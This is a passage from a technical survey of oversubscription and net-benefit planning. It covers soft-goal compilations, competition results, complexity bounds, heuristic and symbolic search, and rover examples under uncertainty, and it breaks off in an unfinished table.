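To represent a condition to avoid, Keyder and Geffner reward its opposite. If Sample1 and Image1 partly duplicate each other, with a term of −3, the compilation gives a reward of 3 for lacking at least one of them. A plan that achieves both forgoes this reward, so its compiled cost is 8 + 2 + 7 + 3 = 20. The pair's net benefit falls from 4 to 1, and 21 − 1 is again 20. An ordinary planning problem can therefore represent negative terms too. Benton found these terms difficult for heuristics based on relaxed plans, and a heuristic may still estimate their effect badly after compilation.

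Katz and Mirkis later adapted the compilation to variables with more than two values. At the end of the plan, the planner adds a penalty for each variable, equal to the highest utility the variable could have given minus the utility of its actual value. This can represent the degrees of satisfaction that Haddawy and Hanks proposed. If block B is worth 1 on a red block, 0.7 on a block of another colour and 0 elsewhere, the penalties are 0, 0.3 and 1.

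### Tests on the 2008 competition problems

The 2008 International Planning Competition had a track for planners that guarantee the highest net benefit. It used 180 problems in six domains, with 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory for each problem. Gamer won by solving 71, ahead of Mips-XXL with 55 and a version of HSP* with 49. Keyder and Geffner compiled the same problems and ran them on versions of these planners built for ordinary goals with action costs, using the same machines and limits.

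| Planner | Problems solved with soft goals | Compiled problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer, all six domains | 71 | Could not run on three |
| Gamer, three domains | 42 | 47 |
| Mips-XXL | 55 | 50 |
| HSP* | 49 | 78 and 71, in two versions |

The best ordinary planner solved 78 problems, seven more than the winner of the net-benefit track. But the compilation made little difference to Gamer and Mips-XXL, and the large improvement in HSP* had other causes too. The net-benefit version of HSP* computed a separate optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals and used a different search algorithm. The experiment shows that well-developed ordinary planners can compete with specialised ones, but it is weaker evidence that compiling soft goals helps a planner that already handles them efficiently.

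Keyder and Geffner also tested planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best. They ran LAMA, the winner of the 2008 competition's track for such planners with ordinary goals, on 110 compiled problems from three of the 2008 domains and the 2006 rover domain. Counting ties, LAMA produced the best plan found on 97 problems, Mips-XXL on 34, SGPlan on 10 and YochanPS on 7. LAMA's count comes from the results by domain; the paper's text gives 98. These counts don't show how much better the best plans were. The test excluded most of the 2006 domains because their soft goals contained alternatives or quantifiers ("every package", "some truck") that the implementation did not support.

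### The opposite result

Benton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion using problems from the 2006 competition. They compared YochanPS, which keeps soft goals, with YochanCOST, which converts them into hard goals with dummy actions. Both planners used the same anytime search. YochanPS solved 14 trucks problems and YochanCOST solved 12. Both solved all 20 rover problems, but YochanCOST's plans were much worse on three of them, and on the harder ones it found nothing better than the empty plan in time. YochanCOST also tended to produce worse plans in the travelling purchaser domain. In the storage and pathways domains, where neither planner solved more than five problems, their plans were equally good.

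Benton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the heuristic. YochanCOST estimates the remaining cost from a relaxed plan, in which giving up a goal looks like a quick way to deal with it. This can mislead a planner. In the rover example, suppose Sample1 is worth 6 instead of 8, and a heuristic picks the lower-cost way to deal with each goal separately. Forgoing Sample1 costs 6 and achieving it alone costs 7. The figures are 4 and 5 for Image1, 2 and 5 for Image2, and 7 and 9 for Sample3. The heuristic therefore favors forgoing all four goals, at a compiled cost of 19. But achieving Sample1 and Image1 together costs only 8, because they share a drive, and forgoing Image2 and Sample3 adds 2 and 7, for a total of 17. AltAltPS made the same mistake when it built its goal set greedily. Although the compilation removes soft goals, the planner still has to work out which goals are worth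 achieving together.

Keyder and Geffner replied that YochanCOST's heuristic was uninformative and led to plans that gave up every soft goal. They added that YochanCOST used an earlier, 2007 version of their compilation and did not fix the order of the dummy actions, which made the search space needlessly large. Benton and colleagues had already observed that the dummy actions could clog the search.

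Neither study isolates the effect of the compilation. Benton and colleagues changed the heuristic along with the treatment of goals, while Keyder and Geffner compared planners that differed in many other ways. On the 2006 rover problems, which both studies used, LAMA produced the best plan on 17 of 20 and YochanPS on 2. This supports Keyder and Geffner's view that the compilation did not cause YochanCOST's poor plans there. YochanCOST's difficulties still matter for soft goals with many alternatives, because each alternative can add actions and LAMA was not tested on such goals.

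### How hard the problem is

Even with soft goals, net-benefit planning is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, as is ordinary planning. A plan may have exponentially many actions, but an algorithm can check it one action at a time, storing only the current state and the cost so far. Van den Briel and colleagues showed in 2004 that net-benefit planning is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Katz and Mirkis note that oversubscription planning is PSPACE-complete too.

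To find out when soft goals do make planning harder, researchers studied restricted planning problems, and their results involve three more complexity classes. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

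Aghighi and Jonsson (2014), in *Oversubscription Planning*, studied how hard it is to maximize net benefit, or simply the number of goals achieved, when actions are limited in the number and type of their preconditions and effects. In every restricted case whose complexity they could determine exactly, the two aims were equally hard, and usually no harder than ordinary planning. The exceptions were cases in which ordinary planning is in P but choosing among goals is NP-complete.

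One exception resembles choosing among observations when some pairs exclude each other. A planner can easily check whether all the observations are possible, because a single excluded pair rules that out. Finding the largest compatible set is the independent set problem, which is NP-complete. At the other extreme, net-benefit planning is in P if actions have no preconditions and each changes only one fact. The planner achieves every goal whose utility exceeds the cost of its least expensive action.

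Aghighi and Jonsson also devised a compilation that removes costs as well as soft goals. It uses an ordinary planner to check whether any plan has a net benefit of at least K, and tracks this with a counter made of true-or-false variables. The counter starts at U, the total utility of all the goals. Each action lowers it by the action's cost, and at the end each achieved goal raises it by the goal's utility. The planner may then lower the counter by any amount, but the counter must end at exactly U + K.

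For the rover, the counter starts at 21. The plan for Sample1 and Image1 lowers it to 13, and the two goals raise it to 25. The planner therefore succeeds for K = 4 but fails for K = 5, which requires 26, more than any plan can reach. The best net benefit must lie between 0 and 21, so halving the range each time finds it in at most five tests. The method is attractive because it can use planners that ignore costs, but Aghighi and Jonsson left experiments for later work, so its practical value remained untested.

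### When a small gain requires a long plan

Standard complexity classes measure a problem's difficulty by the size of its input, n. Parameterised complexity also considers a chosen number k, such as the highest acceptable plan cost. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where c is a constant. f may grow very fast, but the problem can still be manageable when k is small.

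In *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* (2015), Aghighi and Bäckström found a difference between the two problems that the standard complexity classes do not show. If all action costs are positive whole numbers, finding a plan of cost at most k is W[2]-complete. It is therefore unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable, although a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed k. Finding a plan with a net benefit of at least k is para-NP-hard, meaning that it is NP-hard even for some fixed value of k, in this case 1.

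This is probably because a limit on cost also limits the length of a plan, while a plan with a small net benefit can still be long. For example, a plan that costs 1,000 and achieves goals worth 1,001 has a net benefit of 1. Keyder and Geffner's compilation does not remove the difference, because it turns a required net benefit of k into a maximum cost of U − k, which may be very large even when k is small.

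Aghighi and Bäckström (2016), in *A Multi-Parameter Complexity Analysis of Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, added further parameters and found that limiting the total utility of the goals reduced the difficulty most. A plan with a positive net benefit must cost less than that total, so when the total is small, the plan's cost must be low. If every action costs at least 1, the plan must also be short.

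### Net benefit compared with a fixed budget

Katz and Mirkis compared the two main objectives on the same restricted problems. When the goals are independent and each needs one action, oversubscription planning is the knapsack problem, but net-benefit planning can be solved in polynomial time. Suppose three experiments cost 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 8, 6 and 6. A net-benefit planner can judge each one separately, and it accepts all three because each is worth more than it costs. An oversubscription planner with a budget of 10 does best by choosing the second and third, for a utility of 12, even though the first is worth the most and gives the most utility per unit of cost. It has to compare combinations because the experiments share a budget.

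This case is only weakly NP-complete, meaning that it is hard only when the numbers involved are large. Dynamic programming, a standard method, solves it in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the numeric value of the budget, so a budget of a few thousand units is manageable. Strongly NP-complete problems remain hard even when all the numbers are small.

Katz and Mirkis then allowed the goals to depend on one shared variable, but still not on one another. They call this structure a fork. The rover's problem is an example, since each experiment depends on the rover's location. The number of values the shared variable can take determines how hard the problem is.

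| Structure of the problem | Ordinary planning at lowest cost | Net-benefit planning | Oversubscription planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent goals, one action each | P | P | Weakly NP-complete |
| Fork, shared variable with two values | P | P | Weakly NP-complete |
| Fork, shared variable with three values | NP-complete | NP-complete | Strongly NP-complete |
| No restriction | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

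With only two locations, a planner can choose experiments for each of the few useful sequences of drives. Under net benefit it can again judge each experiment separately, but under a budget it has to solve a knapsack problem for every sequence. With three or more locations, choosing the route itself becomes hard. The rover problem has four locations, so large problems like it are difficult under either objective.

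### Finding the best value and getting close to it

Most of these results concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plan can reach a given score. *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) instead classifies the task of finding the best score, assuming the cost budget is at most polynomial in the input length L. It places this task in OptP[L^O(1)] for both objectives. OptP contains problems that ask for the best value among candidates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The expression in brackets limits the number of binary digits in that value, here to a polynomial in L, so there can be exponentially many possible scores.

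If all goals have the same reward and all actions the same cost, oversubscription planning becomes complete for the smaller class OptP[O(log L)], where the best value has only logarithmically many digits. With twenty equal goals, for example, there are only 21 possible scores, from 0 to 20, and a planner can find the best one by answering at most five yes-or-no questions of the form "can a plan within the budget achieve at least this many goals?" Net-benefit planning does not become easier in this way, so oversubscription planning is not the harder of the two under every restriction, although Katz and Mirkis found it harder when goals have different values.

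Even if a principal would accept a plan close to the best, guaranteeing one efficiently can be impossible. Tan and Grastien (2026) proved in *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve more than 7/8 of the largest number of goals that can be achieved together, even if each action has only one precondition and makes only one fact true.

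The proof starts from a logic puzzle with many clauses, each with three ways to satisfy it. A planner sets each variable to true or false, then achieves one goal for every clause satisfied. Achieving more goals therefore requires satisfying more clauses, so the 7/8 limit that an earlier theorem established for the puzzle also applies to planning.

Tan and Grastien found a weaker limit of 94/95 for two kinds of problem in which a planner can quickly determine whether all the goals are achievable together. In one kind, actions have no preconditions. In the other, each action changes one fact and requires only that certain facts be true. The limits also apply to additive utilities, since counting goals is the same as giving each a utility of 1. They concern the worst case, so a planner may come much closer to the best plan on most practical problems, but it cannot guarantee this for every problem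 in polynomial time.

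## Finding the best subset under a fixed cost bound, 2013 to 2026

Keyder and Geffner's compilation reduces net-benefit planning to finding one shortest path. Domshlak and Mirkis saw no such reduction under a fixed cost bound, where the planner must compare many valuable end states. They thought oversubscription planning needed a more exhaustive search than A*, the standard shortest-path algorithm, and could not simply reuse the heuristics of classical planning. From 2013 on, they developed replacements for both A* and those heuristics. As far as they knew, theirs was the first general planner to guarantee the best plan under a cost bound.

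### Branch and bound

Their algorithm, best-first branch and bound, resembles the search in SapaPS but also keeps track of the remaining budget. For a state s reached at cost g, it uses the admissible heuristic h(s, b − g), shortened to h below. The planner begins with the empty plan as its best plan and repeats these steps:

1. Take the open state with the highest h. If its h is no higher than the best plan's utility, stop.
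2. If the state itself has a higher utility than the best plan, record the plan that leads to it.
3. Skip the state if the search has already expanded it at the same or a lower cost.
4. Otherwise, generate its successors. Discard those that exceed the bound and those whose h is no higher than the best utility so far.

A* guarantees the best plan by expanding states in a particular order. Branch and bound can expand them in any order, because it stops only when no remaining state could lead to a better plan. A good order still helps, since finding a good plan early lets the search prune more states.

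The simplest admissible heuristic always returns the total utility of all the goals, which is 21 for the rover. A search that uses it, called a blind search, discards states that exceed the bound but cannot identify unpromising states within it.

### Dividing the budget

To get better estimates, Domshlak and Mirkis used abstractions, which are simplified versions of a problem that treat several states as one. Their planner builds an abstraction for each goal, with at most 1,000 abstract states and only the facts that affect that goal. In the rover example, each abstraction includes only the rover's location and one experiment, so it has 8 states instead of 64.

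If the planner solved each abstraction with the whole budget and added up the results, it would count the rover's 12 units four times. No goal needs more than 9 units on its own, so the estimate would be 21, no better than the blind heuristic's.

Domshlak and Mirkis instead divide both the budget and the cost of each action among the abstractions. Every drive affects all four abstractions, so a quarter of its cost goes to each. An experiment affects only its own abstraction, so its full cost goes to that one.

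| Goal | Share of the drive | Experiment | Total cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Image1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Image2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sample3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |

All four goals together need 12.5 units, slightly more than the budget. Choosing the most valuable set that fits is a knapsack problem, and the solution leaves out Image2. This gives an estimate of 19, still well above the true value of 14 but closer than 21. The estimate is admissible because the shares of a real plan's cost add up to no more than the whole, so the goals the plan achieves always fit into the knapsack.

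The knapsack problem is easy when all goals have the same utility, because the planner can choose the lowest-cost goals first. Domshlak and Mirkis tested only this case, giving each goal a utility of 1. Their experiments therefore apply to a principal who wants as many goals as possible and doesn't care which ones. They proved that, in the same case, a planner could also find the best division of action costs in polynomial time. They did not test this because they found no reasonably efficient implementation of the algorithm it needs.

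The tests used 241 problems from past planning competitions, with a ten-minute limit for each run. The cost bounds were 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the lowest cost of achieving all the goals.

| Heuristic | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget divided among abstractions | 239 | 234 | 222 | 209 |
| Whole budget for each abstraction | 238 | 228 | 211 | 195 |
| Blind | 238 | 226 | 209 | 191 |

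Dividing the budget sometimes reduced the number of expanded states a thousandfold, but at any given bound it allowed the planner to solve at most 18 more problems than blind search. The test included only problems for which the researchers could determine the lowest cost of achieving all the goals, so it probably left out many of the hardest.

### Landmarks that lower the bound

The other technique lowers the bound before the search starts. In classical planning, a landmark can be a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan. Oversubscription planning also accepts the empty plan, so no set of actions meets this definition. Domshlak and Mirkis therefore look for sets of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan with positive utility.

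In their example, a truck at A can drive to B and then to C. Two packages are at B, and delivering each one to C is worth 1. Every drive, loading and unloading costs 1, and the bound is 4. To deliver anything, the truck must drive to B, load a package, drive to C and unload a package there. These four steps give four landmarks, each with a cost of 1. The planner subtracts their total cost from the bound, leaving 0, and makes one use of each landmark free.

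The truck can still deliver one package, but it can no longer load both. Under the original bound, it could have loaded both and driven to C, but it would have had no budget left for unloading. The search avoids those useless states without losing any valuable plan.

When landmarks share actions, subtracting all the landmarks' costs from the cost bound can rule out a valuable plan. Domshlak and Mirkis therefore give each shared action the combined discount of its landmarks. They also add actions that restore a used discount, at a cost equal to that discount, so that a different action can use it later.

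The planner can compute new landmarks each time it finds a better plan. From then on, it looks only for plans that achieve at least one goal missing from each valuable state found so far. This requires no information about how much the goals are worth. If leftover budget has no value, Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal implies that a plan achieving only a subset of the goals met in one of those states cannot be better.

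The researchers tested landmarks on 760 combinations of problem and bound. Using the blind heuristic, the planner solved 81 of them without any search when it had landmarks and 4 when it did not. In each of the 81, it proved that no plan within the bound was better than doing nothing. On several other problems, landmarks reduced the number of expanded states a thousandfold, while adding at most 10 percent to the processing time per state.

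### Two cost functions

Katz, Keyder and colleagues (2019), in *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions*, found a way to use classical heuristics. They give each action a primary cost, which represents utility, and a secondary cost, which represents energy or another limited resource. The planner minimises the primary cost while keeping the secondary cost within the bound. They propose two ways to define the primary cost.

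The soft-goals reformulation adapts Keyder and Geffner's compilation. The original actions now have a primary cost of zero, and forgoing a goal uses no energy, so a plan's primary cost is the utility it fails to achieve.

The state-delta reformulation sets each action's primary cost to the utility of the state before it minus the utility of the state after it, so an action that gains utility has a negative cost. The utilities of the intermediate states cancel out when these costs are summed along a plan, so the total is u(I) − u(s_π), where I is the initial state and s_π is the final state. Minimising this total maximises the utility of the final state. The reformulation needs no extra actions or goals.

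The table shows both reformulations for the rover's best plan under a bound of 12.

| Step | Energy | Primary cost, soft goals | Primary cost, state-delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 0–1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Take Sample1 | 3 | 0 | −8 |
| Take Image1 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Drive 1–2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take Image2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Forgo Sample3 | 0 | 7 | – |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **−14** |

Both reformulations assume additive utility. The state-delta version also requires each action to change the utility by the same amount whenever the planner uses it. If the geologists wanted the rover to finish at location 1, driving away from there would lose utility but driving away from location 0 would not. An action that specified only the destination would therefore need a separate version for each starting point.

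Negative costs can also make abstractions useless. If an abstraction treats the states before and after Sample1 as the same, the action becomes a loop with a cost of −8. A path could repeat that loop forever, so the heuristic would estimate an unlimited gain.

With the reformulations, the planner looks for a single path that must also satisfy a limit on a second cost. This is consistent with Domshlak and Mirkis's argument that one ordinary shortest path is not enough. In 2022, *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* still described it as an open question whether oversubscription planning can be compiled into classical planning with a single cost function.

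### The benchmark set and the strength of blind search

Katz and colleagues also created the first public benchmark set for oversubscription planning, based on classical problems from past competitions. It has 1,667 problems at each of four cost bounds: 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the best known cost of achieving all the original goals. Because they did not require that cost to be proven optimal, they could include harder problems than Domshlak and Mirkis had.

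They tested branch and bound with a blind heuristic and with two established heuristics from classical planning, LM-cut and merge-and-shrink. LM-cut estimates cost from landmarks. Merge-and-shrink builds an abstraction by repeatedly combining parts of the problem and merging similar states. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory.

| Heuristic | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
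| Blind | 1,190 | 897 | 748 | 651 |
| LM-cut, soft goals | 1,139 | 862 | 701 | 615 |
| Merge-and-shrink, soft goals | 1,090 | 829 | 694 | 624 |
| Merge-and-shrink, state-delta | 1,092 | 831 | 695 | 620 |

Blind search solved the most problems at every bound. The heuristics did better in only two domains, both at the loosest bound, and by at most two problems in each. One reason is that LM-cut did not use the energy bound. With unlimited energy, the rover can achieve every goal from any location, so a heuristic without the bound often predicts no loss of utility, and computing that prediction takes time. Merge-and-shrink used the original bound but not the energy left at each state, and in six domains it often failed to finish building its abstraction in time.

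Katz and colleagues did not test every earlier heuristic, so these results do not show that all of them were worse than blind search. They could not obtain the code for Muller and Karpas's 2018 landmark-based method, and they left out Domshlak and Mirkis's planners, which needed substantial adaptation to run on the new benchmarks.

In the benchmark, each original goal has a utility of 10, a randomly chosen 5 percent of facts are worth between 1 and 5, and all other facts are worth nothing. If the rover problem were in the set, each experiment would be worth 10, and having the rover finish at location 2 might be worth 3. A planner would give up one experiment to collect three random facts worth 4 each, even though none of them was an original goal.

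At the 100 percent bound, the budget is large enough for all the original goals, so only the random facts cause conflicts. The benchmarks are useful for comparing how quickly planners find the best plan for given utilities, but they provide no evidence about whether additive utilities match a real principal's preferences or how the planners would perform with numbers a principal had chosen.

### Heuristics that account for the remaining budget

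*A∗ Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning* (Katz and Keyder, 2022) showed that the soft-goals reformulation also makes A* usable. The algorithm expands the state with the lowest total of primary cost so far and estimated primary cost remaining. It tracks secondary cost separately and discards any path whose secondary cost exceeds the bound. When two paths reach the same state, it can discard one only if the other is at least as good on both costs.

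They illustrate the need for better heuristics with an agent at location 0 on a line of three locations. Visiting location 1 is worth 10, and so is visiting location 2. Each move to the next location costs 1. The lowest possible primary cost depends on the bound:

- With a bound of 2, the agent can visit both locations, so the cost is 0.
- With a bound of 1, it can reach only location 1 and must forgo location 2, so the cost is 10.
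- With a bound of 0, it must forgo both, so the cost is 20.

A heuristic that ignores the bound predicts a cost of 0 in every case. Katz and Keyder adapted two heuristics to account for the bound, including h^max, which estimates the cost of achieving several facts as the cost of the most expensive one. Their version excludes every action that, by an optimistic estimate, would require more than the remaining budget. With a bound of 1, it excludes the move to location 2, so the only option is to forgo the goal, and it correctly predicts a cost of 10.

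The other is a version of merge-and-shrink that stores the lowest secondary cost of each step in the abstraction. Before the search, it prepares a list of estimates for different remaining budgets. For the agent's starting location, the list would give 20 for a budget of 0, 10 for a budget of 1 and 0 for a budget of 2 or more. During the search, the planner looks up the entry for the remaining budget.

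Computing the exact answer is NP-hard in general, even on a map that lists every location and road. Katz and Keyder prove this by turning a knapsack problem into a path problem. Each item becomes two parallel roads between consecutive points. Taking one road means packing the item, which adds its weight to the secondary cost. Taking the other means leaving it out, which adds its value to the primary cost.

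In the earlier example of three experiments that cost 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 8, 6 and 6, the path that skips only the first has a primary cost of 8 and a secondary cost of 10. The path that includes only the first has a primary cost of 12 and a secondary cost of 6. Among paths that stay within a budget of 10, the one with the lowest primary cost therefore gives the best selection. An efficient algorithm for all such path problems would also solve every knapsack problem efficiently.

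Katz and Keyder's heuristics avoid this difficulty by excluding only points that no path can reach within the budget. They may combine the low energy use of one path with the low utility loss of another, even if no single path has both. This makes the estimate optimistic, so it remains admissible.

They tested the heuristics on the same benchmarks with 30 minutes and 3.5 GB of memory.

| Search and heuristic | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
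|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound, blind | 1,190 | 897 | 748 | 651 |
| A*, blind | 1,182 | 892 | 743 | 658 |
| A*, h^max without the bound | 1,098 | 812 | 682 | 612 |
| A*, h^max with the bound | 1,170 | 881 | 726 | 631 |
| A*, merge-and-shrink without the bound | 1,170 | 884 | 743 | 659 |
| A*, merge-and-shrink with the bound | 1,178 | 898 | 778 | 701 |

Including the bound improved both heuristics at every level. Merge-and-shrink solved 50 more problems than blind branch and bound at the 100 percent bound, 30 more at 75 percent, one more at 50 percent, and 12 fewer at 25 percent. A tight bound leaves fewer states to examine, so a planner can often check them all before a heuristic saves as much time as it takes to compute. Some of merge-and-shrink's failures came from the implementation, which ran out of memory while building the abstraction on 225 problems. Blind A* solved 35 of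 those.

### Searching whole sets of states

Speck and Katz (2021), in *Symbolic Search for Oversubscription Planning*, made blind search faster with SYM-OSP, a planner that processes sets of states together. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests that determine whether a state belongs to the set. For example, the rover holds Sample1 in 32 of its 64 states, and a diagram can represent all 32 with one test. Diagrams can sometimes represent exponentially many states with only polynomially many tests.

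SYM-OSP explores states in order of cost. At each cost level, it finds all the new reachable states and compares the highest utility among them with the best so far. It stops when it finds a state with the highest possible utility, runs out of new states or reaches the cost bound. For the rover, the best utility rises to 4 at cost 5, 8 at cost 7, 12 at cost 8 and 14 at cost 11. The planner finds nothing better at cost 12, so it returns the plan for Sample1 and both images.

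Because the search goes from lower to higher costs, it also finds the lowest-cost plan among those with the highest utility. The standard objective does not require this, but most users would probably prefer it.

SYM-OSP does not need additive utility either. It represents utility as a similar diagram that ends in numbers instead of yes or no. Speck and Katz's example is u = 2x + xy, where x and y are 1 if their facts are true and 0 otherwise. Achieving y adds 1 if x is true and nothing otherwise. The geologists could therefore include their bonus for Image2 and Sample3 directly, as long as the resulting diagram did not become too large. Hard goals are also easy to add, as the 2022 work on expressive extensions explains. In its example, a rover must reach its next destination with its drone on board, but the photographs the drone takes along the way are optional.

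Speck and Katz tested SYM-OSP on the same benchmark set with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Its better version solved 1,271, 990, 866 and 802 problems at the four bounds, or 3,929 of 6,668 in total. Among planners that examine states one at a time, the best solved 3,524 on the same machines. At every bound, SYM-OSP also solved at least 80 more problems than any planner in Katz and Keyder's table, although those planners ran on different computers.

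SYM-OSP solved more problems than blind A* in 104 of the 228 combinations of domain and cost bound, and fewer in 47. It also lacks a technique that makes symbolic search effective in classical planning, searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. Oversubscription planning has no single goal to search backwards from. The planner could start from every possible level of utility, but it might then have to search the entire state space backwards.

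### Shortening an approved plan

All these planners can choose a completely new sequence of actions. In 2026, Del Toro and colleagues studied a more restricted problem, in which the budget shrinks after operators have approved a plan. The planner may remove actions but not add or reorder them. The remaining sequence must be executable, stay within the new budget and achieve as much utility as possible.

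Suppose operators have approved the rover's 18-unit plan to visit locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and the budget then falls to 16. The best shortened plan skips both images and collects the two samples, for a utility of 15. A new plan could drive directly from location 1 to location 3 and achieve both samples and Image1, for a utility of 19. The shortened plan cannot do this because the direct drive is not in the approved sequence. The method requires keeping to that sequence, so it suits operators for whom approving a new plan would be too slow or risky.

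Even this restricted problem is NP-complete. Del Toro and colleagues solve it in two ways. One builds on a 2025 method by Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp for removing redundant actions from plans. The method goes through the plan in order and lets the planner apply or skip each action. Adding utilities and a budget turns this into an oversubscription problem, which Del Toro and colleagues solve with SYM-OSP.

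The other uses integer programming, with a variable for each action that is 1 if the plan keeps it and 0 if not. Limiting the number of steps does not exclude any possible plans, unlike in OptiPlan, because the approved plan already sets the maximum length. The first version tracked every relevant fact at every step. A refined version tracks each fact only at the start and at steps where an action could change it, which reduced the number of variables by 86 to 99.5 percent.

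The methods were tested on 266 problems, with a 30-minute limit and random utilities from 1 to 10. The budgets were 25, 50 and 75 percent of the original plan's cost.

| Method | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYM-OSP | 169 | 156 | 154 |
| First integer program | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Refined integer program | 266 | 266 | 266 |

Results were similar when all goals had equal utility. A larger budget gives SYM-OSP more combinations of actions to explore but changes only one number in the integer program. Plan length also mattered. SYM-OSP solved no problem whose original plan had much more than 450 actions, while the refined program solved one with 3,537.

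## Uncertain outcomes, deadlines and goals revised during execution, 2006 to 2026

Planners that search under a fixed cost bound work on problems in which the cost of every action is known, computing time is unlimited, and the goals stay the same until the plan ends. A Mars rover can't rely on any of these conditions. Its wheels may slip, daylight passes while it computes, and geologists may revise its goals while it is driving. Any of these can change which goals are worth pursuing after the rover has set off.

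### Goals that depend on what has happened

Suppose the rover has 15 units of energy, and the drive from location 0 to location 1 uses either 4 or 5 units, with equal probability. The utilities are again 8 for Sample1, 4 for Image1, 2 for Image2 and 7 for Sample3. If the rover arrives with 11 units left, it has exactly enough for Sample1 and then Sample3, worth 15. If it arrives with 10, its best choice is Sample1 and both images, worth 14.

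A fixed plan to collect the two samples gets both half the time and only Sample1 otherwise, so its expected utility is 11.5. A fixed plan for Sample1 and the images always yields 14. A rover that chooses between these plans after the drive averages 14.5.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Planners usually compute one by treating the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to one of several possible states with known probabilities. Meuleau, Brafman and Benazera applied this model to oversubscription planning in *Stochastic Over-Subscription Planning Using Hierarchies of MDPs* (2006). A single MDP for the whole problem is too large for standard methods, so they solved several smaller ones repeatedly and passed information between them. The resulting policies are usually suboptimal, but they are optimal under assumptions that held for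 the rovers in the study.

Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues (2009), in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains*, search for the optimal policy directly, with an algorithm called HAO*. Each state has a discrete part n, which records the goals achieved so far among other facts, and a continuous part x, the time and energy left. The value of a state is

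V(n, x) = max over actions a of E[R(n′, x′) + V(n′, x′)],

where n′ and x′ describe the state after the action, R is the reward for reaching it, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. When the rover can do nothing more, V is zero. The planner rewards each goal only once and adds the rewards together, so it assumes additive utility. It has no reason to save energy except to achieve further goals, although the principal can add a reward for what is left.

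In a small example, the rover is beside a rock worth 10, and another rock worth 20 is some distance away. Under the best policy, the rover analyses the nearby rock if it has little time and energy. If it has more, it skips that rock and drives to the other, and if it has more still, it analyses both.

The realistic tests simulated K9, a prototype rover that could examine a rock only if its camera had tracked the rock since the start of the drive. The rover might lose track of a rock on the way and could not find it again. Each extra rock it tracked made driving slower and used more energy. The rover therefore had to decide before moving which goals to keep available.

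The largest test had 6 goals, 11 locations and about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ discrete states. Even with the maximum time and energy, the rover could reach only 22,866 of them. HAO* generated 4,321, and the optimal policy used 44. Giving the rover more energy did not always make the search longer, because a rover with plenty of energy sometimes needs fewer alternatives in its policy.

### Expected utility and the chance of complete success

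Meuleau and colleagues maximise expected utility. A planner that instead maximised the probability of achieving every goal could choose very differently.

Suppose the rover has 16 units of energy, and a shortcut to location 1 crosses soft sand. The normal road is safe and takes 4 units. The shortcut takes 2, but the rover has a 40 percent chance of getting permanently stuck in the sand. Achieving all four goals takes 18 units by the normal road and 16 by the shortcut.

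| Choice | Result | Expected utility | Chance of all four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal road | Sample1, Image1 and Sample3 | 19 | 0 |
| Shortcut | All four goals, or none | 0.6 × 21 = 12.6 | 60% |

A planner that maximises expected utility takes the normal road, while one that maximises the chance of complete success takes the shortcut and would do so even if the chance of getting through were 1 percent. The second planner, like a classical planner, values complete success at 1 and everything else at 0, so it will risk any number of partial results for a better chance at the full set. This suits someone who can use the results only if they are complete.

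A planner that maximises expected utility is risk-neutral about utility, so it treats an even chance of 14 or nothing as equal to a certain 7. If the rover had a 95 percent chance of crossing the sand, the shortcut's expected utility would be 19.95, and the planner would take it, accepting a 1-in-20 chance of losing everything to add one image worth 2.

Whether the geologists would agree depends on how they chose their numbers. Haddawy and Hanks obtained utilities by asking about gambles, so those numbers already reflect the principal's attitude to risk. If the geologists scored only the scientific value of each result, their numbers leave out attitude to risk. A cautious principal might, for example, want the planner to average the square roots of the total scores. The shortcut would then score 4.35 and the normal road 4.36, so the rover would stay on the road.

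### Goals that lose value with time

In the 1990s, the planner PYRRHUS already let goals lose value after a deadline. PDDL3, the competition language, instead charges a fixed penalty for a missed deadline, however late the goal is. Benton, Coles and Coles (2012), in *Temporal Planning with Preferences and Time-Dependent Continuous Costs*, point out that this is right for a passenger who arrives after the ferry has left, but not for a delivery to a shop that is one second late. Their planner, OPTIC, accepts penalties that rise gradually. In their test problems, a goal achieved at time t has the penalty

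- 0, if t is no later than a first deadline d₁;
- P × (t − d₁) / (d₂ − d₁), if t is between d₁ and a second deadline d₂;
- P, the full penalty, if t is later than d₂.

Their example is a truck that delivers three kinds of fruit to different towns. Apples keep for 20 days, oranges for 15 and blueberries for 10. The shortest trip takes 15 days, but the blueberries spoil on the way and the oranges arrive with no shelf life left. A longer trip delivers everything in time to sell.

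| Order of deliveries | Length of trip | Days left for apples, oranges, blueberries | Total days left | Total share of shelf life left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
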